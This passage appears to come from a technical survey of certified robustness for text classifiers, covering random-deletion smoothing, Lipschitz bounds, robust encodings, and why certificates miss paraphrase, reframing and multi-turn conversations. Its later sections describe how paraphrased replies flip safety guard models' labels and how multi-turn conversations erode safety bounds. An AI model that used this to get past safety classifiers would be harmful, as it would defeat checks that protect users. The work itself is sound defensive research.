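Closing the gaps removes the dependence on position. For example, whenever the procedure deletes "really" from "a really great film", it leaves a random copy of "a great film". Substitutions work in a similar way. If the attacker changes "great" to "dull", the procedure leaves a random copy of "a film" whenever it deletes "great" from the original text or "dull" from the altered one.

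The general argument uses the longest common subsequence, z, which is the longest sequence of units that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the original text x has a units outside z, and the altered text x′ has b. The procedure deletes all a extra units of x with probability pᵃ. When it does, its effect on the remaining units is the same as ordinary random deletion applied to z. Let μ be the share of copies of x that get the leading label, and q the same share for copies of z.

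Copies of x that keep at least one extra unit make up 1 − pᵃ of the total, so they can contribute at most that much to μ. The rest of the vote must come from copies of z:

pᵃ q ≥ μ − (1 − pᵃ).

The leading label's share on x′ is at least pᵇ q, because x′ loses all its extra units with probability pᵇ. Combining the two gives

share on x′ ≥ pᵇ⁻ᵃ (μ − 1 + pᵃ).

A substitution adds one unit to both a and b, an insertion adds one to b, and a deletion adds one to a. The table shows the resulting guarantee after r edits of one kind. The last column gives the radius for two labels, with a deletion rate of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.99.

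| Edits made to x | Guaranteed share after r edits | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | μ − 1 + pʳ | 6 |
| Insertions | μ pʳ | 6 |
| Deletions | 1 − (1 − μ)/pʳ | 37 |

The radius for deletions is much larger because every copy of a shortened text is also a possible copy of the original. If all copies of x had the same label, no number of deletions could change the vote.

Substitutions are the worst case. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that a substitution lowers the guaranteed share of the leading label and raises the possible share of its rival, without the offsetting factor that pure insertions or deletions bring. The bound for substitutions therefore covers any mixture of r edits. If the label needs a share of at least ν to win, the certified radius is

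r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With two labels, ν is normally 0.5.

Unlike SAFER's bound, this one is not the best possible for the given vote shares. The exact worst case is too hard to compute because the same copy can arise in several ways, as when the procedure deletes either "very" from "very very good". The true radius may therefore be larger than the certified one.

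### How the radius depends on the deletion rate

With p = 0.9, μ = 0.99 and ν = 0.5, the formula gives 6.39, so the radius is 6. Deleting only half of the units gives 0.97, which rounds down to 0. A more confident classifier helps very little, since even a unanimous vote at p = 0.9 still gives a radius of 6. A radius of 40 needs a deletion rate of about 98.3%, which would leave three or four words of a 200-word review.

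Huang and colleagues developed the method for malware detection, where the units are bytes. Their best-known figure, a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, measures robustness for Windows programs, not text. Programs are long enough to be classified even after losing most of their bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 bytes, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%. That rate leaves about 1,250 bytes of a 250,000-byte program, but would leave only one word of a 200-word review.

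The median radius for programs was 6 bytes at a deletion rate of 90%, 13 at 95% and 68 at 99%, almost exactly what a unanimous vote allows at each rate. The deletion rate alone therefore determines the radius for a typical program. Lowering the share of votes needed to call a program malicious also raised the median radius for malicious programs, to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy, but it reduced the radii for harmless ones.

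### Results on text

CERT-ED randomly deletes space-separated words from a text, joins the remaining ones into a string and passes it to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. For tasks with several labels, CERT-ED also uses the runner-up's share of the vote. The label is constant within radius r if the leading label's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2(1 − pʳ), which is the general rule for smoothing with δ = 1 − pʳ. If the leading label has 70% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the radius at p = 0.9 is 3. The *RS-Del* formula, which does not use the runner-up's share, would give 2.

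The next table shows the median radius in words, with clean accuracy in brackets. SpamAssassin is a collection of emails for classification as spam or legitimate. The column headings give the average text length.

| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | AG News (38 words) | IMDB (231 words) | SpamAssassin (228 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 (94.8%) | 0 (94.3%) | 0 (98.2%) |
| 80% | 3 | 2 (93.3%) | 1 (89.6%) | 3 (97.8%) |
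| 90% | 6 | 3 (91.7%) | 2 (88.3%) | 6 (97.8%) |
| 95% | 13 | 3 (87.8%) | 3 (85.6%) | 10 (97.8%) |
| 99% | 68 | 0 (25.1%) | 6 (68.0%) | 25 (84.2%) |

At a deletion rate of 99%, about two thirds of the copies of an average AG News article are empty, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics. IMDB reviews and emails have similar lengths but very different certified radii. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on a single word, such as "not", which random deletion usually removes. Spam seems recognizable from almost any handful of its words. A radius of 25 covers the insertion of any 25 words, enough for a short message, so the correct label of some emails could change within that radius.

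A word-level certificate also covers typos. Most typos change one word, but adding a space can split a word in two, and deleting a space can join two words. Each of these counts as two word edits, the most that a single character edit can cause. A radius of six words therefore covers any three character edits. It also covers six misspelled words, however badly each is misspelled.

CERT-ED certified larger sets than RanMASK, the masking method, on four of five datasets. To compare the two kinds of certificate, Huang and colleagues count the texts in each perturbation set, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 entries. On a collection of satirical and genuine news, CERT-ED's sets were up to 10¹⁰ times larger at the same accuracy. Each additional word edit multiplies the count by about ten million, so this gain is equivalent to one or two edits. RanMASK did better on the short AG News articles, probably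 because masking preserves a text's length and word positions. Deletion is faster because it produces shorter copies. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

On IMDB reviews, the TextFooler attack reduced an unprotected RoBERTa to 8.0% accuracy, while CERT-ED kept 54.0% and RanMASK 53.0%. On SpamAssassin, the unprotected model kept 36.2% and CERT-ED 95.5%. Some of the accuracies under attack are inflated, because each attack had ten minutes per text and the researchers counted a timeout as a failed attack. On the satirical news, every CLARE attack on the smoothed classifiers ran out of time, so their accuracy under attack was the same as their clean accuracy.

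### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A single deletion rate suits neither a 50-word review nor a 500-word one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length. Their units are again words separated by spaces. For a text of n words the rate is

p(n) = max(p₀, 1 − k/n),

so longer texts keep about k words on average and shorter ones use the minimum rate p₀. For IMDB, with p₀ = 0.9 and k = 23, a 100-word or 230-word review loses 90% of its words and a 460-word review loses 95%.

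The earlier proof does not apply directly, because an insertion or deletion changes the text's length and therefore its deletion rate. Adding one word to the 460-word review raises the rate from 95.00% to 95.01%. The original and edited texts can still produce some of the same copies, but the probability of each copy changes, and the change depends on how many words the copy keeps. The new proof assumes that the leading label's votes come from the copies that lose the most probability. An algorithm then tries every combination of r insertions, deletions and substitutions, and increases r until the bound fails.

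A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep in each group. The table compares mean radii in words, counting mislabelled texts as 0, and gives clean accuracy in brackets. LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news.

| Test set | CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five labels | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
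| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

On Yelp, an unsmoothed RoBERTa scored 69.3%. All three methods scored more than ten points lower and certified less than one edit on average.

Huang and colleagues report that their certificates cover up to 10³⁰ times as many texts as earlier ones, which corresponds to four or five more word edits. Much of that gain comes from deleting more words rather than from adapting the deletion rate. When CERT-ED deletes 95% of the words instead of 90%, its median radius on SpamAssassin rises from 6 to 10 with no change in clean accuracy. AdaptDel+'s certified sets on the same emails correspond in size to a radius of about 11.

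### Limiting the effect of one edit

These smoothing methods run the classifier 5,000 times per text and give probable guarantees. LipsLev, by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, aims for a certain guarantee from a single run, which they call one forward pass. It limits how much one character edit can change the scores. Let g(x) be the lead of the predicted label's score over a rival's, and let d(x, x′) be the edit distance in characters. Suppose a constant G satisfies

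|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for all pairs of texts. Then r edits can reduce the lead by at most Gr, and the certified radius is g(x)/G, rounded down. With a lead of 2.7 and G = 1, the radius is 2. If there are several rivals, the smallest radius counts.

G is called a Lipschitz constant. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual definition assumes numerical inputs and does not directly apply to text. LipsLev therefore measures changes to the input by the number of edits. Inside the network, it uses a related distance between sequences of vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length.

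LipsLev works for convolutional networks that apply the same weights to each window of neighbouring characters, pass the results through ReLU and add them up over all windows. An insertion shifts the windows far from it but doesn't change how much they contribute to the sum. A replaced character appears once at each position within a window, so its total effect is at most the distance between the old and new embeddings multiplied by the sum of the weight sizes over all positions. The published formula for G uses this sum, the largest value among the embedding lengths and the distances between pairs of embeddings, and the difference between the two labels' final weights.

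For insertions this constant can be too small, because an insertion also separates characters that shared a window. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols with embeddings 0 and 1, the ten weights of a window alternate between 1 and −1, and the lead is the sum over all windows. The formula gives G = 10. The text 01010101011010101010 has two adjacent 1s in the middle. Inserting a 0 between them makes the symbols alternate throughout and raises the lead by 15. The published theorem is therefore sound for replacements but not for every insertion or deletion. In the experiments, the certified share at one edit never exceeded the robust accuracy from an exhaustive check, which is reassuring but does not prove that each certificate was valid.

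Ordinary training makes G far too large for certification. On SST-2, G ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on the measure of vector length, and no sentence had a certificate. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the calculated G at or below 1. This lowered clean accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%.

The table adds interval bounds and a second edit to the earlier AG News results for the network with a clean accuracy of 74.80%.

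| Measurement | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Robust accuracy, checking every variant | 62.07% | too slow |
| Certified by interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible |
| Certified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per article. Its bounds are not always tighter than interval bounds, which certified 61.5% of IMDB reviews at one edit, compared with 31.4% for LipsLev. LipsLev did best on long news articles from a fake-news collection, certifying 75.3% at two edits, though the test covered only 50 articles. Longer texts were also easier to certify on AG News and SST-2. The score is a sum over all windows, so a long text can build up a larger lead, while the limit on how much one edit can change the score stays the same.

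On AG News, CERT-ED has a median radius of 3 words, which covers any single typo, and a clean accuracy of 91.7%. It is a much better classifier for a user who accepts 95% confidence instead of certainty.

### Tokenizers and other obstacles

Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending LipsLev to transformers. The first is the tokenizer, which may split a misspelled word into several tokens. One character edit can therefore cause several token edits, and LipsLev would need a proven limit on how many.

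A transformer could read single characters instead, but such models do poorly at character-level classification, including a version of the IMDB task. The third obstacle is that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no value of G works for all inputs. Researchers have modified image transformers to avoid this problem, but their methods use distances between numerical inputs and do not carry over easily to edit distance.

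CERT-ED avoids all three obstacles by deleting words before the tokenizer runs. The tokenizer and the transformer together form the base classifier, and the proof makes no assumptions about either.

### One code for many typos

A different approach removes the effect of typos before classification. *Robust Encodings* (2020) proposes a fixed function α that turns a sentence into a code, followed by a classifier g that reads only the code. The prediction is

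f(x) = g(α(x)).

If every allowed variant of x has the same code, the label cannot change, whatever g is. If the variants have a few different codes, running g on each code shows whether the label is constant. This check is exact, so certified accuracy equals robust accuracy. The classifier g can be of any type, including a transformer, and is trained as usual on encoded sentences. The same encoding can be used for many tasks.

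Encoding words this way can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. A five-letter word has about 280 one-typo variants, so a sentence of ten such words has about 10²⁴ variants if each word may contain one typo. If each of nine words keeps the same code under every typo and the tenth can receive either of two codes, only two encoded sentences need to be checked.

However, g cannot distinguish between words that share a code. If the attacker may make any one character edit per word, and every typo must receive the same code as the original word, then "not" and "now" must share a code because "nof" is a typo of both. Chains of typos merge more words, so "good" and "bad" would also share a code, through "god" and "gad". Grouping synonyms caused the same problem, but here the merged words need not have related meanings.

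A less strict encoding could keep "not" and "now" apart by giving "nof" the code for "not" only. But "nof" is also a typo of "now", so "now" would have two possible codes, its own and the code for "not". A sentence with 20 such words could have about a million codes to check. The classifier could also still be robust on "The ending is now good" only if it gave that sentence the same label as "The ending is not good", because the typo "The ending is nof good" would have the same code as the second sentence.

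## Why the certificates do not cover paraphrase, reframing or several messages

A classifier can have certificates for typos, synonym swaps and inserted words but none for an ordinary rewording. The argument has three premises:

1. A certificate guarantees f(x′) = f(x) only for texts x′ in the perturbation set N(x).
2. The perturbation sets in use contain texts that differ from x by word-for-word replacements or by a limited number of edits.
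3. Most rewordings of x differ from it by more than that.

A certificate for x therefore does not cover most rewordings of x. The classifier may label them correctly, but nobody has proved that it does.

Premise 1 is the definition of a certificate. Premise 2 also holds for recent work: Bouri and colleagues allow only synonym swaps, *CluCERT* uses Hamming distance, and Huang and colleagues use edit distance. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, but test only formatting changes, typos, invisible characters and markup. Their guarantee covers random changes and holds with a chosen probability, so it does not rule out a single harmful change.

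A certificate for word substitutions does not cover rewordings that change the number of words. *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that is robust at "the movie was good". This means it must also be right on "the film was good" and "the film was nice", but not that it is right on "an enjoyable thriller". That phrase adds a genre, so it is not a strict paraphrase, but it expresses the same opinion. The synonym set cannot contain it, because every text in the set has four words and this one has three.

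### Counting the edits

An edit-distance set can contain texts of different lengths, so it could in principle include the thriller. The table counts edits in words.

| Text | Edits from "the movie was good" | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| the movie was bad | 1 | positive becomes negative |
| the movie was not good | 1 | positive becomes negative |
| the film was nice | 2 | still positive |
| an enjoyable thriller | 4 | still positive |

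No radius includes the thriller and excludes the negative reviews. A radius of 4 includes all three texts, and a radius of 0 excludes every text except the original.

Counting in characters gives the same result. Changing "was" to "wasn't" takes three insertions. The phrase "an enjoyable thriller" has 21 characters including spaces, and at most nine of them can come from the original sentence, so producing it takes at least 12 edits.

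The thriller shares no words with the original, which might make it seem an extreme case. But a paraphrase can be far away even if it reuses nearly every word:

- The critics who saw it early loved the film
- The film was loved by the critics who saw it early

Turning the first sentence into the second takes eight word edits, while replacing "loved" with "hated" takes one. The eight edits are five insertions that put "the film was loved by" at the front and three deletions that remove "loved the film" from the end.

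*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger collection, built from 209 questions in HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Most of the questions were 10 to 20 tokens long. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases of each question and 15 edits that changed its meaning, and three other language models checked the results. Many of the meaning-changing edits altered only one or two tokens, while the paraphrases routinely replaced words and rearranged the sentence.

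### Enlarging the radius

Better methods that certify larger radii would not solve this problem, because a larger radius can also cover texts with the opposite label. For "the movie was good", a radius of 4 would cover the thriller example, but it would also cover every other text of up to four words, since four edits are enough to replace or delete the whole sentence. A classifier with that certificate would have to label "what a dreadful film" positive. The certified radius of a useful classifier therefore has to stay far below 4. The ceiling derived earlier is 0 for this sentence, because inserting "not" reverses the correct label.

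Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reject the same proposal for images. Two altered photographs can be equally far from the original by the usual measures, even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change by those measures.

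They also tested a network for handwritten digits that was, at the time, the most robust known against small changes in brightness. They changed only the background, leaving each digit and the pixels around it alone. The digits stayed readable, but the network's robustness to these changes was 0%. A distance limit large enough to include the altered images would also have included images of other digits, so a better defence of the same kind was unlikely to help.

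### Whether certified training helps outside its set

Another reply is that training for certificates might teach a network something general about language, so that it does better on rewordings even without a proof. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiments bear on this. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 in the ordinary way and with interval bounds (IBP), 20 networks of each kind. They then tested the networks on three features of language that word swaps do not capture:

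- negation, as in "This horror movie is not very boring"
- mixed sentiment, where a sentence praises one thing and criticizes another but has a clear overall verdict
- sarcasm, such as a suggestion to throw a film into the ocean

The test sentences come from templates with known labels, with names, genres and adjectives filling the gaps. The IBP training used boxes that extend 0.001 or 0.01 from each embedding in every coordinate. The table shows average accuracy on the templates.

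| Test | Network | Ordinary training | IBP, 0.001 | IBP, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | fully connected | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Negation | convolutional | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | fully connected | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Mixed sentiment | convolutional | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm | fully connected | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| Sarcasm | convolutional | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

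The ordinary networks scored about 90% on the SST-2 test set but did no better than guessing on any of the three features. IBP training produced no consistent improvement. It significantly raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on negation, but only to about 50%, the same as guessing. It lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy on mixed sentiment by 18 points or more. The 63.5% accuracy on sarcasm is an average over networks whose results had a spread of about 40 points, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.

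La Malfa and Kwiatkowska repeated the test on sentences that other researchers had collected from real reviews. The fully connected networks' scores changed by less than three points on negation and mixed sentiment, but on sarcasm they fell from 71.3% to 55.8% with the smaller boxes and to 52.2% with the larger ones.

These results may not hold for every kind of certified training. The networks had only three layers and about 40,000 parameters. The embedding space was about 3.2 across, so boxes this small may have contained few neighbouring words or none. Jia and colleagues trained on boxes that contained whole synonym sets, and nobody has run the same tests on their networks.

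Other changes to training helped more. When La Malfa and Kwiatkowska added many examples of negation to the training data, the accuracy of LSTMs on the negation templates rose from 47.7% to 63.9%, though fully connected networks hardly improved. BERT, which had learned from a large body of text before its training on SST-2, scored 79.3% on negation, 69.7% on mixed sentiment and 84.6% on sarcasm, even though it was about as accurate as the small networks on SST-2 itself. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that this earlier training matters more than the network's depth or use of attention.

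### How labels change under paraphrase

Certificates leave paraphrases undecided, so the remaining evidence comes from testing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tests guard models, which classify a language model's replies as safe or unsafe. They score each reply from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means "safe". One model gave 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations". The second reply differs slightly in meaning because it hints that the request was unsafe, but both are refusals and should count as safe.

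For the main test, the language model Qwen 1.5 4B generated replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. It then paraphrased each reply and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos counted a flip if at least one accepted paraphrase changed the label. They grouped the replies by original score as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) or confidently safe (0.75 or above). The table gives the share of replies with a flip. The averages weight the three groups equally, and the last column shows the average after the training described below.

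| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe | Average | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% | 44.5% | 24.7% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% | 29.8% | 15.7% |
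| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% | 35.0% | 6.5% |

Flips are unsurprising for ambiguous replies, because a small change can move the score across 0.5. They matter more among replies that a model had confidently called unsafe. Between a third and three quarters of those had a paraphrase that the model called safe. Safe replies rarely flipped. The percentages in the "confidently unsafe" column are rough, because the round figures there mean the group was probably small for some models.

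Some flips were probably justified, because Qwen accepted some paraphrases that changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked Qwen's judgments against sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Of the pairs Qwen accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a human rating of 4 or more. Requiring Qwen's confidence to be at least 98% raised this to 92%, but Qwen then found only 6.5% of the similar pairs. In one accepted paraphrase, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still lets authorized people in, and LLaMA Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Scores also varied across two sets of 15 to 18 phrases that Pinneri and Louizos wrote by hand, one of refusals and one of agreements.

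They then trained the models to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. If p₁, …, pₙ are the scores of the paraphrases and p̂ is a common target, the training reduces

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Training for consistency needs no correct labels, but the choice of target matters because a model that rates every reply safe is perfectly consistent, just as a constant classifier has a certificate for every text. With the mean score as the target, scores drifted upwards. Some models no longer rated any reply confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a test set with human safety labels.

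Pinneri and Louizos therefore based the target on how the scores were distributed. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score as much less safe, it is the 75th, and otherwise it is about the 40th. This keeps outliers from pulling the target towards them. The average flip rate fell for all six models, by between 45% and 81% of its original value. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.2 to 3.3 points for five models and fell by 0.1 for the sixth. But both ShieldGemma models still labelled only 49% of the BeaverTails replies correctly, even though their labels had become more consistent.

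The improvement carried over only partly to paraphrases in new styles, such as legal language or pirate speech. Flips fell among confidently unsafe replies for all six models, but rose among confidently safe replies for three. For Granite Guardian 8B, one of the three, they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Training on a sample of paraphrases can make flips rarer, but it gives no guarantee for a paraphrase outside the sample.

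### Reframing can change the correct label

A paraphrase should have the same label as the original text, so a classifier that labels them differently has mislabeled at least one. Reframing, however, presents the same content with a different stated purpose, speaker or setting, which may change the correct label.

Suppose someone receives a spam email and forwards it to a colleague with ten words at the top: "My bank warned me about this email. Is it fraud?" The forwarded email is a legitimate question. But if the original email has a certified radius of ten words, the classifier must call the forwarded version spam too, so the certificate guarantees the wrong label. CERT-ED reached radii of this size on emails. A longer introduction would take the email outside the certified radius, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

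La Malfa and Kwiatkowska give a shorter example, "it is false that the movie is good". The words "it is false that" contain no opinion of the movie on their own, but adding them reverses the sentence's judgment of it.

The relevant context may also lie outside the text. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) studies safety judgments about requests that come with an image. The same request can be acceptable with one image and unsafe with another, so the study pairs each of two requests with each of two images and specifies which of the four judgments should differ. It notes that a model can label a request correctly without using the image if the wording gives the answer away. Testing each request with only one image would not reveal this.

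If the same text has different correct labels in two contexts, a classifier that reads only the text must be wrong in at least one of them, and certifying it does not fix the error. A classifier that also reads the context can be right in both, but then its label cannot be constant over a set that includes the text in both contexts. The goal would have to be to keep the label constant when only the wording changes, and to change it when a change in context changes the correct label.

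For AI systems that act on a user's behalf, the context includes what the user has allowed. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tests such agents on tasks where a harmless request can lead to harmful actions. A language model labels each attempt using a list of actions that would be unsafe in that task, taking into account permissions, evidence and consequences. Three people reviewed 300 attempts to check these labels. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average, and the model's labels matched the majority's on 90.0% of attempts. Even with the context spelled out, a few cases had no agreed label, and a certificate cannot determine what their label should be.

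Whether a label should stay the same when a message is reframed depends partly on whether anyone can check the new frame. If a system has a record that a user holds an administrator's account, that permission can change the correct label. If the user merely claims to be an administrator, the operator may prefer that the label stay the same. It is reasonable to certify that such claims don't change the label, but someone must first decide, as a matter of policy, which claims should count.

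### Several messages

In a conversation, the correct label may depend on messages that look unrelated. Suppose a classifier decides whether a medical question needs an allergy warning, and a user sends two messages:

- I'm allergic to penicillin
- Can I take amoxicillin for a sore throat?

Suppose a user writes "I'm allergic to penicillin" and then asks about taking amoxicillin. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so the conversation needs a warning, although neither message needs one by itself. Both messages could have valid certificates for the label "no warning". If the first message were "I'm allergic to cats", both labels would still be "no warning", but the conversation would not need a warning. A rule that combines only the labels of single messages therefore cannot distinguish the two conversations, however robust those labels are. *Guarding with Judgment* describes the same problem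 with harmless images and text that become harmful in combination.

The classifier could read the whole transcript instead. It could then give the right answer, but it would need a new certificate, and the edit distances would be much larger. Suppose someone splits a 40-word text into four messages, and an assistant writes a 30-word reply after each of the first three. The transcript has 130 words, so its edit distance from the original text is at least 90. With random deletion, certifying a radius of 90 would require a deletion rate above 99%, which would leave about one word of the transcript.

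Changing one word in the user's first message may also lead to a completely different reply from the assistant, and later messages may respond to that reply. Two transcripts can therefore differ in many more places than the user edited.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out a related mistake in certifying text that a model writes one token at a time. A certificate for the tenth token is valid only if the first nine are fixed, so it no longer applies if an attacker can change any of them.

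They solve this for attackers who tamper with a model's training data. For each token, they compute how many training examples an attacker would have to alter to change that token, assuming the earlier tokens stay the same. They then take the smallest of these numbers. An attacker who alters fewer examples cannot change the first token, so the assumption behind the certificate for the second token holds, and so on to the end. For OLMo-1B, with the simplest of their methods, the certified beginning of a reply averaged 6.14 tokens when the attacker could alter one training example and 0.50 tokens when the attacker could alter nine.

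The argument assumes that the prompt stays the same while the attacker changes something else. This assumption fails in a conversation because the user writes part of the text before each reply. Ghitu and Wicker also certify sets of replies over several turns, but again only against tampering with training data. They leave attacks through the prompt as an open problem.

### Multiplying the guarantees

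Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, address conversations directly. Their guarantee concerns the safety of the conversation after each reply, and the language model's replies are partly random. Let p be the lowest probability that a conversation stays safe for one more turn, over all safe histories and all messages the user is allowed to send. The chance that it stays safe for k turns is then at least

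pᵏ.

The proof shows that if each turn stays safe with probability at least p after any safe history, then all n turns of a conversation stay safe with probability at least pⁿ. The bound p must hold for every safe history because the user can see each reply and steer towards the history where the next turn is most likely to fail. A certificate for a single message covers only one history, so multiplying such certificates does not give a bound for the whole conversation.

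Even with a valid p, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of turns grows. With p = 0.95, the bound is 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50, and it stays above 90% for only two turns. A better proof cannot improve on pᵏ without further assumptions, because the chance of k safe turns is exactly pᵏ if each turn is safe with probability p independently of the others.

Liu and colleagues propose two assumptions that might give better bounds. One is that similar conversation states form groups, and that conversations rarely move between these groups. If a turn within a group is safe with probability 0.98 and a move between groups is safe with probability 0.7, a 20-turn conversation with three moves has a bound of 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. That is higher than the 12% from multiplying 0.9 by itself 20 times.

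The other assumption, called safety persistence, is that with probability at least β a turn leaves the conversation safe and also keeps most of its distance from unsafe states. This gives a bound of βᵏ. A turn that meets both conditions also meets the first, so β cannot exceed the true value of p. The paper presents βᵏ as an improvement when β is larger than p, but a calculated β above the calculated p means that the figure for p was too low, and the higher figure could have gone into pᵏ directly. In the experiments, β was 0.79 and p was 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B.

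The experiments allowed up to five character edits per message. Combining both assumptions, Liu and colleagues report these bounds on the chance that the whole conversation stays safe:

| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 28% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 13% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 8% |

For LLaMA-2-7B, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe fell to 2% at 20 turns. Allowing seven character edits per message instead of five lowered the five-turn bound from 36% to 24%. In 100 trials with random edits of the permitted size or similar static attacks, the model stayed safe for five turns 66% of the time, far above the bound.

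These figures are estimates, not certificates in the sense used so far. Liu and colleagues found the groups by clustering 500 safe conversations and estimated the probabilities from 100 samples per group. Sampling can show how a model usually behaves, but p is a minimum over every safe history, including those that no sampled conversation reached. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to a reference message at each turn. Liu and colleagues say that it does not extend to messages reworded more freely.

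A single bad conversation would invalidate a guarantee that covered every possible conversation. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, instead bound the probability of a catastrophic reply when a conversation is drawn from a distribution they define. The bound can cover several turns and varied wording, but it holds only for that distribution, which a user who chooses messages deliberately need not follow.

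### Attackers bound by content

Much of the research on certificates assumes an attacker who receives a text and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked how often real attackers face such a limit. They distinguish five kinds of attacker, according to what the altered input must achieve:

- people cannot tell it from the original
- it keeps the content of a given original
- it looks genuine to a person
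- it carries some required content, with no particular original
- it can be anything

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) reports no convincing real case in which an attacker must start from a given input and make only changes that people cannot notice. A spammer, for example, needs the advertisement to reach its readers but can write the email from scratch. Certificates for a thousand known spam emails cover only a small set of variants of each, while the spammer can choose any email that carries the advertisement. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally does start from an original, but viewers will put up with obvious changes to the picture as long as they can follow the fight.

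An attacker who can submit any text may not need to alter one, because they can look for a text that the classifier already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues therefore argue that a defence that lowers clean accuracy should count as making a system less secure, unless its designers can show otherwise. Jia and colleagues' robust training lowered clean accuracy, so an attacker who could submit any film review would have more misclassified reviews to choose from.

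Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this. He thinks the share of errors on a random test set matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. A network with more errors could then be safer if its errors were harder to exploit. The right trade-off would depend on how often attackers are present and what they do.

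Small edits do matter where attackers use them. Gilmer and colleagues praise an earlier spam filter whose designers noticed that spammers were misspelling words typical of spam and built the filter to withstand it. The filter still made mistakes, but it addressed a tactic spammers were using at the time. A certificate for typos is justified for the same reason wherever senders rely on misspellings.

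## Regions of embedding space as a stand-in for meaning

Many paraphrases are far from the original in edit distance, so some researchers measure distance between embeddings instead. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a whole sentence into one embedding and is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. "The critics who saw it early loved the film" is eight word edits from its passive version, but their embeddings may be close.

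Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, build certificates on this idea in four steps:

1. Generate altered versions of a sentence, including paraphrases written by a language model.
2. Compute the embedding of each version with a sentence encoder E.
3. Draw a region S that contains all these points.
4. Prove that a small classifier N, which reads only the embedding, gives every point in S the same label.

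The complete classifier is f(x) = N(E(x)). If the proof succeeds, f gives the same label to every sentence whose embedding lies in S, including sentences nobody has generated. The encoder can be a large transformer because the proof does not involve its internal calculations.

### Balls, boxes and hulls

The simplest region is a ball, which contains every point within distance ε of the original sentence's embedding. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, the ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε. A ball extends equally far in every direction, but paraphrases may spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others.

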